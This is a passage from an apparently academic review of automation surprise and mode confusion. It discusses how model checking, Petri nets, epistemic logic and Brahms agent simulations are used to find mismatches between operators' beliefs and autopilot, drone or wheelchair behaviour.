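The autopilot compares the new altitude with the one at which it began the capture, here 25,000 feet. The cockpit never displays that number, so no mental model built from what the pilot can see will always be right, and no compromise between the two models would help. A pilot could in theory note the altimeter reading when the capture begins, but Rushby points out that this is unrealistic to expect of someone flying an aircraft.

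This surprise had already happened in 1989. A crew climbing to 27,000 feet had just passed 26,500 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing, so slowly that neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. In their report, the crew called this a design flaw. Rushby agreed, and suggested either adding a light that shows whether the aircraft will level off or redesigning the system so that changing the dial always sends the aircraft to the new altitude.

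The argument holds for the 737's autopilot, but "most" is harder to defend. Rushby's evidence was three autopilots, on the MD-88, the A320 and the 737, which he and his colleagues had picked because they were known to surprise pilots. Even among these, the MD-88 fits the argument less well, because in the diagrams by Rushby and colleagues the pilot's model has three states and the autopilot's has four, and a pilot could surely learn a fourth. The display changed when the autopilot entered ALT CAP, but not in a way the captain could have used in time. Simpler mode logic also wouldn't prevent the surprises in Trippe and Mauro's reports that began with a crew's programming mistake, though a better display of the programmed path might.

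### Counting only the differences that matter

Rushby's comparison is stricter than necessary because it requires the pilot's belief to match the machine exactly. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) relaxes this requirement in two ways.

One study of a robotic wheelchair compares the user's mental model with the machine's behaviour only in what matters for safety. The commanded speed could be any whole number from −42 to 84 centimetres per second, but the study reduces it to three values: standing still, slow and fast. A user who expects 81 and gets 82 therefore does not have a mode confusion in the study's sense.

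They also allow the user to be vague. Someone who dials a telephone number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, doesn't know which, and is surprised by neither. The same person would be surprised if their own phone started to ring, or if nothing happened at all. So the machine must never do anything that the mental model rules out, and must never refuse to do something that the model says it must. Computer scientists call this relation refinement. Let *R* be the machine's behaviour and *M* the user's mental model of it, both reduced to what matters for safety. Let *S* be the user's senses and *S′* what the user believes those senses can pick up. Then there is no mode confusion if

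traces(*S*(*R*)) ⊆ traces(*S′*(*M*)) and failures(*S*(*R*)) ⊆ failures(*S′*(*M*)).

A trace is a sequence of events that can occur, and a failure is a trace together with a set of events that may be refused after it. Defined in terms of failures, "mode confusion" covers every safety-relevant surprise, including that of a driver who knows lane keeping is on but overestimates how sharply it can steer, as well as that of a driver who is wrong about the mode. A vague mental model also has a drawback, because a user who expects several possible outcomes has to keep track of all of them.

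The comparison can fail in several places because the formula has several parts. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), Bredereke and Lankenau listed the first three causes in the table below. They added the fourth in 2004. The examples use the lane-keeping driver.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the machine or its surroundings | The driver doesn't know that worn markings can switch the system off. |
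| Wrong simplification | The driver once learned this but leaves it out when thinking about the bend, as if it had no bearing on safety. |
| Wrong observation | The driver is checking a mirror when the icon turns grey. |
| Wrong processing | The driver sees the icon turn grey and then forgets. |

The causes call for different remedies, but an incident alone may not show which cause was responsible. The MD-88 captain may not have known that ALT CAP disarms the capture, or may have known it but not noticed that the autopilot had entered ALT CAP.

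Bredereke and Lankenau tested the approach on Rolland, a powered wheelchair that brakes for obstacles and steers round them while its user holds a joystick. They wrote the machine's model from its source code. For the mental model they "interviewed" Lankenau himself, who had driven the wheelchair extensively. The two models came to about 720 lines, and the checker explored around 100,000 states, far more than Rushby's 14. The study turned up three problems:

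- The back of the wheelchair swings out in a turn, and the user can't see obstacles there, so the chair may brake for no visible reason. Bredereke and Lankenau noticed this while writing down what the user can see, and the checker later confirmed it.
- The user feels the joystick move at once but feels the chair respond only after a delay, and can give a second command before noticing the effect of the first. They judged this harmless at the chair's speed of 6 kilometres per hour.
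- Lankenau believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. In fact the user can turn them while the chair stands still, which may be the only way to get round an obstacle just ahead.

The third finding is the most impressive, because Lankenau had even seen the source code and still did not know that he was wrong. The repairs mostly changed the simulated user. Bredereke and Lankenau corrected Lankenau's belief about the wheels, added the blind spot to the simulated user's mental model, and assumed that the delay would never matter. They also suggested a warning light for the blind spot. The checker then found no further mode confusions, but this proof covers only one expert user, and only while his mental model stays the same. They did not run an experiment to test whether other users would be surprised in the same places.

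### Adding the aircraft

Rushby's MD-88 model contains an autopilot and a pilot but no aircraft. Bass and colleagues regard this as a valid objection, because the aircraft's behaviour is what surprises pilots, and they may never know which mode the autopilot is in. They use the speed protection on older Airbus aircraft as an example.

A pilot can tell the autopilot to descend at a fixed angle. If the aircraft then exceeds its maximum speed, speed protection switches the autopilot to a mode that prioritizes airspeed and flies to the altitude set on the panel. On approach, crews normally set that altitude to the one they would climb to if they had to abandon the landing, so it may be above the aircraft. Extending the flaps lowers the maximum speed. A crew that extends them too early can trigger the protection and make the aircraft climb at full thrust while they are trying to land.

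Something similar happened to Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 from Bucharest, as it approached Paris Orly on 24 September 1994. The pilots disconnected the autopilot but left on the automatic throttle, which kept commanding high thrust. They also trimmed the aircraft fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and held the nose down manually. When they relaxed their pressure on the controls, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled. After this and similar incidents, Airbus changed the protection so that the autopilot makes the descent shallower instead of switching modes.

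In 2000, Crow and colleagues reproduced the surprise with about ten rules that treated the speed only as above or below the limit. Their checker found the unwanted climb in the old design and no problem in the new one. Bass and colleagues wanted to include the aircraft's motion, which required real numbers for altitude and speed. Because a checker can't handle the exact equations of flight, they used rough relations instead, such as that an aircraft gains altitude when its nose is up.

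With real numbers there are infinitely many states, so the program cannot visit them one by one. Instead it asks whether a violation can occur within *k* steps. If *I* describes the permitted starting states, *T* the permitted steps from one state to the next, and *P* the property that should always hold, the program looks for states *s*₀ to *s*ₖ that satisfy

*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ ¬(*P*(*s*₀) ∧ … ∧ *P*(*s*ₖ)).

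The program tries *k* = 1, then 2, and so on. Here the property *P* is that the aircraft never climbs more than 90 feet in one step while the pilot's mental mode is "descend". If the program finds no violation, one may still exist beyond the last *k* it tried.

Rushby (2016) describes two scenarios that the program found in *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*. The first was unrealistic, because the aircraft's speed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, which triggered the protection, and later fell to zero while the aircraft climbed. Rushby then added constraints that allowed the speed to change by at most 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to pitch. The second scenario was realistic. The aircraft is at about 3,000 feet, with 3,291 set on the panel, when the pilots begin a descent. They extend the flaps at a speed of about 200, which lowers the speed limit from 400 to 180.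 The autopilot switches to a climb, and the aircraft rises to 3,291 feet while the pilots still expect to descend.

Some of the pitch values remained unrealistic, so Rushby worked with Gabriel Gelman and Karen Feigh of the Georgia Institute of Technology to reproduce the scenario in their simulator. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) used the Tarom case to show why model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. The fuller study, *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014), found the Tarom surprise with both methods, and the simulation also revealed other surprises in the same speed protection logic.

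The checker's advantage is that it produced the combination of panel altitude, descent and early flaps without anyone scripting it. Its aircraft model is too rough to show whether the combination is physically realistic, but the simulator can. Everyone involved already knew about Flight 381, so the study is better evidence that the two methods work together than that they would have predicted the incident.

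Houser, Bolton, Feigh and colleagues have since combined the methods in the other order. They start from a simulated run and use formal checks to explore what could happen around it. They look for moments when a person has too many actions to perform or remember, or when two actions compete for the same resource. Rushby's method cannot find such problems because his simulated pilot has unlimited attention. Other work adds estimates of human error to a model checker, so that it can determine both whether an outcome is possible and how likely it is.

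Researchers have also rebuilt the MD-88 case as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states. Others have run model checkers on Brahms agents, whose beliefs are much richer than a single yes or no about the capture. Rushby's models became more detailed mainly on the machine's side. In the 2016 model, the aircraft had continuous speed and altitude, but the pilot's mental mode was still just climb, level or descend.

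## When one agent acts and the other does not know

To use Rushby's method, an analyst has to write down how the operator thinks the machine works. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais tried to avoid this step. They model what the operator and the machine can each do, and look for actions by one that leave the other unable to continue as planned.

Belief-based agent models treat the operator and the automation as two agents acting on the same vehicle. An autopilot counts as an agent because it can change modes without the pilot's consent, and sometimes in spite of what the pilot does. A conflict occurs when the two agents' actions tend to take the system to different states and the difference matters for safety or for the mission, even though each agent may be following a sensible plan.

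| Conflict | What the agents disagree over | Example with two agents flying one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A limited resource | One agent needs thrust to climb and the other needs it to turn, and there is not enough for both. |
| Logical | Goals | The aircraft is at 4,000 feet. One agent wants to climb to 6,000 and the other wants to descend to 2,000. |
| Knowledge | Information | Both agents want to be at 5,000 feet. One estimates that the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other that it is at 4,000. |

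Pizziol et al. classify the two automation surprises they studied as knowledge conflicts. One was the MD-88's lost altitude capture, and the other happened to the researchers' own colleagues.

### The Ressac flight

The French aerospace laboratory ONERA developed its own automated piloting modes for Ressac, an unmanned Yamaha helicopter. ONERA used it for research on autonomous decision making, intended for search and rescue, according to the laboratory's *The ReSSAC project's helicopter drone*. In July 2011 a team was using it to test planning software. The plan had three phases: fly to waypoint alpha, then to beta, then to gamma. One pilot followed the flight at a ground station and another stood in the field. A safety pilot could take over at any moment with a switch that cut off the automation, but the software could not detect the switch's position. About a dozen other people were checking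 the flight or doing other jobs.

During phase 1 it began to rain, and the safety pilot took over to land the drone. On the way down, the drone happened to pass over waypoint alpha. The software registered this and moved on to phase 2. When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed back control, and the drone set off for beta, although the team expected it to resume its flight to alpha. Nobody understood what the drone was doing. The team thought it was a failure and began to panic.

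Pizziol and colleagues reconstructed the flight as a Petri net, a diagram of places, which stand for states, and transitions, which stand for changes between them. A token in a place means that the system is in that state. A transition can fire only if its event occurs while all the places leading into it hold the required tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. One part of this net represents the software and the other represents the operators' procedure.

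| Event | Software's phase | Phase in the operators' procedure | Is the procedure running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone heads for alpha | 1 | 1 | yes |
| It rains and the safety pilot takes over | 1 | 1 | no |
| The drone passes over alpha | **2** | **1** | no |
| The safety pilot hands back control | **2** | **1** | yes |

The operators' procedure moves to phase 2 when the software reports that the drone has reached alpha, but only if the procedure is running at the time. The software sent its report while the procedure was suspended, so the report had no effect. When the procedure resumed, the software was already in phase 2 and would never send that report again. The operators' transition from phase 1 to phase 2 is therefore dead, meaning it can never fire.

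The software's information was out of date too. The rules allowed a change of phase only under autopilot, but the software couldn't detect the switch, so it still recorded the autopilot as being in control when the drone passed over alpha.

### Dead transitions and hidden transitions

To find moments when the two phases differ, a program needs an analyst to specify which combinations of marked places count as a disagreement, because it can detect only tokens in differently named places. Pizziol and colleagues consider it hardly possible to list all these combinations. This is too pessimistic for a small system, since Rushby needed only one equation to define when the pilot and the MD-88's autopilot agreed. Still, a program can search for dead transitions without any information about what the places mean.

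The lane-keeping example shows how a dead transition arises. Suppose one token stands for the car's actual mode and another for the mode the driver is aware of, and both start at "on". When the driver presses the button to switch the system off, both tokens move to "off", so this transition needs both at "on". When worn markings switch the system off, only the car's token moves, and the driver's "switch off" transition is then dead. The driver can still press the button, but this will switch lane keeping on.

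Pizziol and colleagues call a transition hidden if the other agent can see neither the transition nor its consequences. A later paper, *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014), reserves "hidden" for cases in which the system gives no feedback and uses "unseen" for feedback that the pilot misses. The transition was unseen in the case of the driver who was checking a mirror when the icon turned grey. Both kinds have the same effect on the tokens, but a hidden transition is a design defect, whereas an unseen one is a weakness that may cause trouble.

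A dead transition does not always mean a conflict. When a drone completes its mission as planned, the transitions between mission phases are all dead because there is nothing left to do. In the later paper, Pizziol and colleagues also check whether each dead transition fits a known pattern. In the basic pattern, the automation changes state by itself and the pilot's token does not move. In one variant, the autopilot cancels a pilot's command without the pilot noticing, and in another, a command changes a second setting as a side effect.

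### Sharing the decision or informing the operator

They propose either removing the hidden transition, so that the state changes only when both agents take part, or keeping it and informing the other agent when it occurs. Ressac's software could have waited for the ground pilot to confirm each new phase, or the ground station could have displayed "phase 2, heading for beta" when the safety pilot handed back control.

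Sharing the decision is the more reliable remedy, but it isn't always possible. An autopilot has to disconnect if the aircraft's speed goes outside the range the autopilot can handle, whether or not the pilot agrees.

Informing the other agent works well if that agent is a computer, but a person may miss the message or misunderstand it. Pizziol and colleagues represent this with a "pseudo-firing", after which the operator's token has several possible positions. The operator may believe the system is in the new state, the old state, or a third state that is also wrong.

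An experiment with a ground robot shows how easily people miss such messages. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) had 23 people steer the robot by video until they could read the words on a target. When the robot was close to the target, the experimenters triggered a low-battery warning and the robot began to drive itself back to base. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the new mode flashed twice, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". The participants had practised this exact situation.

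In the control group, 8 of 12 people kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said afterwards that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen. For the other 11 participants, the interface removed the video for one second, showed an explanation in its place for three seconds, and then restored the video with the explanation on top for another three. All 11 noticed the battery failure and 10 let the robot go home. The last one carried on deliberately, believing there was enough power left. Dehais and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing what the operators were staring at. But no group saw the explanation in the middle of the screen without losing the video first, so the explanation and its position may have caused much of the improvement.

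### Testing the predictions in a simulator

In their 2014 study, Pizziol and colleagues tested whether the transitions they had identified in advance would cause trouble for real pilots. They designed an autopilot based on several existing ones, modelled it as a Petri net, and found three automatic transitions that were certain to cause a deadlock. Ten general aviation pilots, with 55 to 12,000 hours of flying experience, then flew a 15-minute scenario containing all three.

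The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment. They took a tutorial on the autopilot and had to explain its logic correctly at least twice. They then trained for an hour in the simulator, where they practised recovering from all three situations. Two pilots each avoided one of the conflicts by flying more slowly.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
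| Climbed towards another aircraft instead of staying level, because the speed was close to the maximum | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed, and so did not level off at 11,000 feet | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent, because high speed called for a climb but the target altitude was below the aircraft | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The first conflict came shortly after take-off, when the pilots were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the second, they were watching the altimeter because the aircraft was about to reach its target altitude. They only had to press the autopilot button, but needed between 3 and 37 seconds to take their first relevant action.

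In the third conflict, only one pilot said he had understood what the autopilot did. The others said it had failed, although it was working as designed and they had practised the situation that same day. This lends some support to De Boer and Dekker's view that many of the malfunctions reported in the Dutch survey were misunderstandings.

The results show, as hypothesized, that the three transitions can cause conflicts that pilots don't resolve. But the study did not compare these three with automatic transitions that the analysis had classified as harmless, so it does not show that a Petri net is good at picking out the dangerous ones. The analysis also treated all three alike, though pilots coped far better with the second. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicts came in the same order for every pilot and that workload differed between them, so differences between the conflicts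 are hard to interpret.

### What the operator does and what the operator thinks

In their first paper, Pizziol and colleagues contrast their approach with Rushby's. They make no assumption about the pilot's mental model and take "the objective viewpoint of what the Pilot actually does". The analyst therefore doesn't have to conduct interviews, consult training manuals or argue over whose misconceptions to include. This also makes the method easy to transfer, since the same pattern of tokens can describe a drone, an airliner or a car.

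But the model still includes beliefs. The pilot's token in the 2014 study represents what the study calls "objective situation awareness". It moves when the pilot acts or perceives a message from the autopilot, and the study assumes that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic and what each message means. In effect, every pilot has a perfect mental model and goes wrong only by missing information. The approach therefore can't detect surprises that come from misunderstanding the rules. Lankenau's false belief that the wheels of his wheelchair straightened whenever it stopped would not appear in such a net, because he had missed no message.

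The net also cannot determine which messages a pilot will miss. In the first conflict, the autopilot signalled its climb by showing the new vertical speed in red. The researchers judged this display poor and assumed that pilots would overlook it. Seven of the nine did, but that prediction came from the researchers' judgement of the display, not from the search for deadlocks. The researchers also say they cannot guarantee that the model finds every conflict. Pizziol's doctoral thesis, *Conflict prediction in human-machine systems* (2013), extends the model to handle uncertainty about what the operator has noticed, with the aim of detecting conflicts during a flight.

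### What an operator can know

Some of this judgement can be replaced by a definition of what a display allows its user to know. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, take one from the logic of knowledge. The operator's local state is all the information available to the operator at a given moment. Two situations are indistinguishable if the operator's local state is the same in both. If *K*φ means "the operator knows that φ", then

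*K*φ is true in situation *x* if and only if φ is true in every possible situation that the operator cannot distinguish from *x*.

Moses and Shamo give the example of an aircraft with a single light that means "wheels up". The light is off when the wheels are locked down, but also while they are still moving. A pilot who sees that the light is off may believe, even correctly, that the wheels are locked, but does not know it. An operator knows something in this sense only if it is true in every situation the operator cannot rule out. The actual situation is always one of these, so whatever the operator knows is true, while a belief can be false or true by luck.

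Under this definition, the operator knows everything that follows logically from the display, which is unrealistic. Moses and Shamo therefore add "bounded knowledge", which the operator reaches by reading the display, drawing the conclusions that come automatically, and then applying the rules of a mental model once. Bounded knowledge can be false, so it is closer to belief than to knowledge.

They then set two requirements for a design. The operator's bounded knowledge must be sound, meaning all of it is true, and adequate, meaning the operator also recognizes every unacceptable state as unacceptable. If an unacceptable state and an acceptable one give the operator the same information, no mental model can meet both requirements, because the operator will reach the same conclusion in both states and be wrong in one. More training cannot solve this, so the designer has to change the display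 or the machine.

Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator entered the treatment data and then corrected it so quickly that the machine did not register the correction. The screen showed the new values while the machine used the old ones. Since the screen looked the same as it would have after a successful correction, the operator could not have known that anything was wrong. Moses and Shamo propose that the machine block treatment after a change and not show that it is ready until it has processed the new data. They prove that this design meets both requirements.

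The proof assumes that the operator reads the display and understands it. The autopilot's unexpected climb in the simulator would pass the same test, because the red figure gave the pilots information they didn't get in level flight, yet most of them missed it. The test can therefore identify displays that need changing, but a display that passes may still not work. Moses and Shamo also warn against adding an indicator for every fact the operator needs.

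### From an unsafe action to a false belief

Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, uses a similar logic to work backwards from what a pilot does to what the pilot believes. The logic has rules that connect knowledge with belief. Whatever a pilot knows, the pilot also believes, and whatever a pilot believes, the pilot believes that he knows. A further rule is that pilots act only if they believe the action is safe. Suppose that a pilot does something unsafe:

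1. The pilot believes that the conditions for doing it safely are met.
2. They are not met, so the pilot does not know that they are.
3. The pilot believes that he does know, so he is unaware of his own ignorance.

The third step matters for display design because a pilot who does not know that he is missing something has no reason to look for it, so the cockpit has to bring it to his attention. Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that would detect an unsafe input and dim the less important displays until the pilot corrected the input. This resembles the countermeasure that Dehais and colleagues tested on the ground robot.

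Ahrenbach applies the logic to Air France 447. Ice probably blocked one of the aircraft's airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without some of the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings lose lift. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach concludes that the pilot must have believed the protection was still working, and calls this "the only explanation".

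*Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, by Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, also models this accident, using a program that lists the pilot's observations, beliefs, rules and actions step by step. When these contradict each other, the program looks for minimal sets of observations, beliefs or rules that the pilot could have ignored to make the rest consistent. There are usually several such sets, and each gives a different possible state of mind. In one, the pilot disregards the stall alarm and believes that the aircraft is flying too fast, which would make pulling the nose up the correct response. A warning that the stall protection was off would have corrected the belief that Ahrenbach describes, but a pilot who thought he was flying too fast would still have had a reason to pull up.

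## How a Brahms agent represents an operator

A pilot's response to a warning depends on the pilot's other beliefs and on whether the pilot is free to notice it. Rushby's simulated pilot had one belief about the capture and no other tasks. A Brahms agent can have many beliefs, and its tasks take time, so something can change while it is busy with another task.

Researchers at the Institute for Research on Learning and the telephone company NYNEX started developing Brahms in the early 1990s as a tool for redesigning businesses. According to Clancey's *Brahms Research Project*, one of them coined the name as a joke, from "Business Redesign Agent-based Holistic Modeling System". Development later moved to NASA's Ames Research Center. NASA has used Brahms to model how pilots, air traffic controllers and automated systems interact (Hunter, Raimondi and colleagues, 2013, *A Synergistic and Extensible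 Framework for Multi-Agent System Verification*).

### The parts of a model

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Holds an actual value | The autopilot is off. |
| Belief | Holds one agent's version of that value | The captain believes the autopilot is on. |
| Detectable | Turns a fact into a belief while the agent is doing a particular job | The captain sees the mode light while scanning the instruments. |
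| Thoughtframe | Draws new beliefs from existing ones, in no simulated time | Believing the autopilot is off, the captain concludes that someone has to fly. |
| Workframe | Starts activities when the agent's beliefs satisfy a condition, called a guard | Believing that someone has to fly, the captain takes the controls. |
| Activity | Takes up simulated time | Typing in a new route takes 30 to 60 seconds. |
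| Communication | Copies beliefs from one agent to another | The first officer tells the captain that the autopilot is off. |
| Geography | Sets out places and the travel times between them | The captain needs 20 seconds to get back from the galley. |

In Brahms, agents usually represent people and objects represent equipment. An agent's guards test its beliefs, whereas an object's guards normally test the facts. A simulated autopilot therefore responds to the aircraft's actual altitude, while the simulated pilot responds to what the pilot believes the altitude is. According to the language reference from Ejenta, which now licenses Brahms, a modeller can also make an object's workframe test the object's own beliefs. That option would suit an autopilot with a faulty sensor.

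An activity is only a name and a duration. *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Stocker, 2013) gives the example of an activity called "dig hole" that lasts 400 time units but doesn't create a hole. To create the hole, the modeller adds a "conclude" statement, which can change a fact, the agent's belief, or both. If it changes only the belief, the agent thinks it has dug a hole when it hasn't. A modeller could use the same method to represent a pilot who presses a button and wrongly assumes that it worked.

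A detectable belongs to a workframe and works only while that workframe is active. When the agent detects the fact, the detectable can abort the workframe, suspend it, skip its remaining activities or let it continue. The modeller therefore has to decide which changes the pilot can notice during each job.

Location is an exception, because Brahms updates beliefs about it automatically. Sierhuis, Clancey and van Hoof explain in *Brahms* that every agent knows where it is and which other agents and objects are in the same area. If the captain leaves the cockpit, the first officer immediately stops believing that the captain is there. This default is reasonable for a cockpit but less so for a large control room.

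### One cycle of a simulation

A simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Each agent runs the thoughtframes whose guards match its beliefs, starting with the highest priority, until none is left. One conclusion can set off another.
2. Each agent that is in the middle of a workframe checks that workframe's detectables.
3. Each agent chooses the highest-priority workframe whose guard matches its beliefs. If several new ones tie, the simulator picks one at random.
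4. The simulator works through the chosen workframe until it reaches an activity, then draws a duration between the activity's minimum and maximum.
5. The scheduler finds the activity with the least time remaining, moves the clock forward by that amount and subtracts it from all the others.
6. The cycle starts again, unless no agent has anything left to do.

For a long time the simulator's own code was the only exact definition of this cycle. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues, in *A Formal Semantics for Brahms*, wrote the first mathematical one. It describes each agent by a list of nine items, which include its beliefs, its current workframe and its stage in the cycle, and gives rules for getting from one list to the next. Let *B*ᵢ be the beliefs of agent *i* and *W*ᵢ its set of workframes. In simplified form, the rule for step 3 is

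chosen workframe = the *w* in *W*ᵢ with the highest priority such that *B*ᵢ satisfies guard(*w*).

The facts do not appear in this rule, so they can affect what an agent does only by changing its beliefs. Step 5 moves the simulator's clock from *T* to *T*′ = *T* + min(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ), where each *d* is the time left in one agent's activity. In an example by Stocker and colleagues, a student studies for 3,000 seconds while a clock tower takes 3,600 seconds to reach the next hour. The simulator jumps to 3,000 seconds, when the tower has 600 seconds left. The student has no access to the simulator's clock and learns the time only from the tower.

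A workframe with a higher priority can interrupt one already running. The agent later resumes the interrupted workframe where it stopped, even partway through an activity. If priorities are equal, the agent continues with its current workframe. Activities can also contain other activities. A pilot typing in a route as part of flying an approach is still flying the approach, so the detectables of that larger activity stay active.

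### What 70 per cent certainty means

Hunter and colleagues give this example of a belief update:

`conclude((Pilot.checkStall = false), bc:70, fc:70)`

The letters "bc" stand for belief certainty and "fc" for fact certainty. When the simulator reaches such a line, it draws a random number and makes the update only if the number is no higher than 70. The 70 therefore determines how often the update happens, not how confident the pilot is. In about 70% of runs the pilot becomes certain that checkStall is false, and in the rest his belief doesn't change.

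If the modeller changes the line to "bc:70, fc:100", the fact always changes, but the pilot's belief changes in only about 70% of runs. Detectables have a similar setting, the detect certainty, which sets the chance that the agent notices a fact.

The code that Hunter and colleagues published draws a number from 1 to 98, so the actual probability is 70 in 98, or about 71%. The difference from 70% hardly matters, because the modeller chose the 70, and it is only as reliable as the evidence for it.

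### A pilot and an autopilot

In the following invented model, a pilot needs to enter a route change, and the autopilot disconnects after 20 seconds. The notation is simpler than real Brahms code.

```
object Autopilot
    fact and belief:  mode = on

    workframe hold_altitude
        when the fact is mode = on
        do   hold the altitude                     20 seconds
             conclude mode = off                   fact 100%, belief 100%
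             tell Pilot that Autopilot.mode = off  2 seconds

agent Pilot
    beliefs:  Autopilot.mode = on
              route_change = waiting

    thoughtframe need_to_fly
        when I believe Autopilot.mode = off
        conclude hands_needed = yes

    workframe fly_by_hand           priority 10
        when I believe hands_needed = yes
        do   fly the aircraft                      300 seconds

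    workframe enter_route           priority 5
        when I believe route_change = waiting
        do   type the new route                    30 to 60 seconds
             conclude route_change = done

    workframe watch_instruments     priority 1, repeats
        when I believe Autopilot.mode = on
        detect Autopilot.mode = off                70%, then abandon
        do   scan the instruments                  10 seconds
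```

At the start, the pilot's beliefs match the guards of both enter_route and watch_instruments, and enter_route runs because it has the higher priority. Suppose the simulator draws 45 seconds for the typing. The autopilot's activity is shorter, so the clock jumps to 20 seconds, when the autopilot disconnects and starts its message. The clock then jumps to 22 seconds, when the message arrives and corrects the pilot's belief that the autopilot is on, which has been false for only two seconds. The thoughtframe then adds the belief that the aircraft needs to be flown by hand, and fly_by_hand interrupts the typing with 23 seconds left.

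Now suppose the modeller changes "belief 100%" to "belief 0%" in the autopilot's conclude line, and the simulator draws a typing time of 60 seconds.

| Time | Fact: autopilot is | Pilot believes it is | Pilot's workframe | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | on | on | enter_route | The pilot starts typing. |
| 20 s | off | on | enter_route | The autopilot disconnects but still "believes" it is on. |
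| 22 s | off | on | enter_route | The message ends without passing on any belief. |
| 60 s | off | on | watch_instruments | The pilot finishes typing and turns to the instruments. |
| After that | off | on | watch_instruments | The pilot fails to detect the change, which has a 30% chance of happening. |

The message fails because a sender in Brahms can pass on only beliefs that it has. The autopilot never acquired the belief that it was off, so it could not send that belief. Sierhuis and colleagues demonstrate the same effect in a model of a lunar mission. When they disable one line of the model, an agent sends a message without one of its intended beliefs.

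The length of the typing activity matters because the only detectable for the mode is in watch_instruments, so the pilot cannot notice the change while typing, however bright the light is. If the modeller put the detectable in a larger "fly the aircraft" activity that included the typing, the pilot would have a chance to notice at once. Beliefs can still arrive by other routes during a long activity, which is why the message got through in the first run.

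When the pilot finally looks at the instruments and misses the change, the pilot still falsely believes that the autopilot is on. The guard on watch_instruments requires that belief, so watch_instruments continues. Nobody is flying the aircraft, but the pilot is doing what the model prescribes for someone with that belief. To turn this into an automation surprise, the modeller would add the aircraft's altitude, a thoughtframe that predicts a steady altitude whenever the pilot believes the autopilot is on, and a detectable for the altitude.

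A message that the autopilot sends always reaches the pilot, because Brahms copies the belief to the receiver when the communication takes place, whatever the receiver is doing. To model a pilot who can miss a chime, the modeller has to make the chime a fact that the pilot must detect, or send the message through another object. Sierhuis and colleagues used an intermediate object for telephones, modelling voice mail that the receiver had to listen to before learning anything.

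The model can also represent a pilot who knows the mode but misunderstands it. If need_to_fly instead led the pilot to conclude that the autopilot would soon reconnect by itself, the pilot would hear the message, believe it and go on typing. Pizziol and colleagues' tokens cannot represent this kind of mistake.

### Where the goals are

The pilot in this model presumably wants to stay at the right altitude, but the code doesn't state that goal. The modeller implies it by giving fly_by_hand a priority of 10 and enter_route a priority of 5.

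Brahms resembles a belief-desire-intention (BDI) system, but it represents only beliefs directly. Its users differ somewhat on what counts as a desire or an intention. Sierhuis and colleagues treat some of an agent's beliefs as its desires, and its workframes and thoughtframes as its intentions. Stocker treats guards as desires, because an agent whose beliefs match a workframe's guard in effect wants to carry out that workframe. He treats the currently active frames as intentions. The difference does not affect a simulation, but it leaves open to interpretation what the pilot was trying to do.

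AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents, has explicit goals. An exclamation mark indicates something the agent wants to achieve, and a question mark something it wants to check. Plans start when the agent gains or loses a belief or a goal. A modeller could give the pilot the goal `!hold_altitude` and two plans for it: watch the instruments if the autopilot is on, and fly by hand if it is off. This pilot would make the same mistake as the Brahms pilot if it had a false belief about the autopilot. But the program would state the goal of both plans, so the modeller could have the pilot try the second plan when the first failed to hold the altitude.

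Jason, an extension of AgentSpeak, can also label each belief with its source. This would help in studying surprise, because a modeller may need to treat a pilot who saw the mode light differently from one who assumed the mode. Brahms does not label beliefs this way, but its viewing tool lets a modeller look up what an agent believed at any moment and which beliefs triggered a workframe.

Stocker chose Brahms over AgentSpeak and two similar languages for modelling teams of people and robots. Brahms was designed for modelling people, and it has time and geography built in, while the others need extra code for them. He accepts that the others could probably model these teams too.

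Shared goals are harder to represent in Brahms. Stocker explains that if three agents have to lift something together, the modeller writes a separate workframe for each and links the guards so that the workframes start and finish at the same time. A captain and a first officer who share the task of monitoring the autopilot would need similar treatment.

### Practice instead of procedure

The designers emphasized activities because of their experience with Sparks, a commercial program for modelling business processes. Sparks was useful for persuading managers that a new process would save money, but it could represent only an idealized flow of tasks. It could not represent people doing several things at once, helping each other informally or breaking off to take a phone call, although workplace studies had found that such behaviour played a significant part in how the work got done.

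Sierhuis and colleagues set out to model "work practice", meaning what people actually do in particular places and with particular tools. *Social Practices* (2022), which discusses Brahms as one way of simulating social behaviour, notes that an organization's formal plans can become useless when they differ from practice.

The distinction matters for automation surprise because a simulated crew that follows the manual will check the mode display whenever it should, and so will rarely be confused about the mode. Rushby's use of the training manual makes sense for showing that a design can surprise even a well-trained pilot. But it can't reveal problems caused by habits that a modeller has to learn about from observation, such as both pilots looking down at the same moment during a late change of runway.

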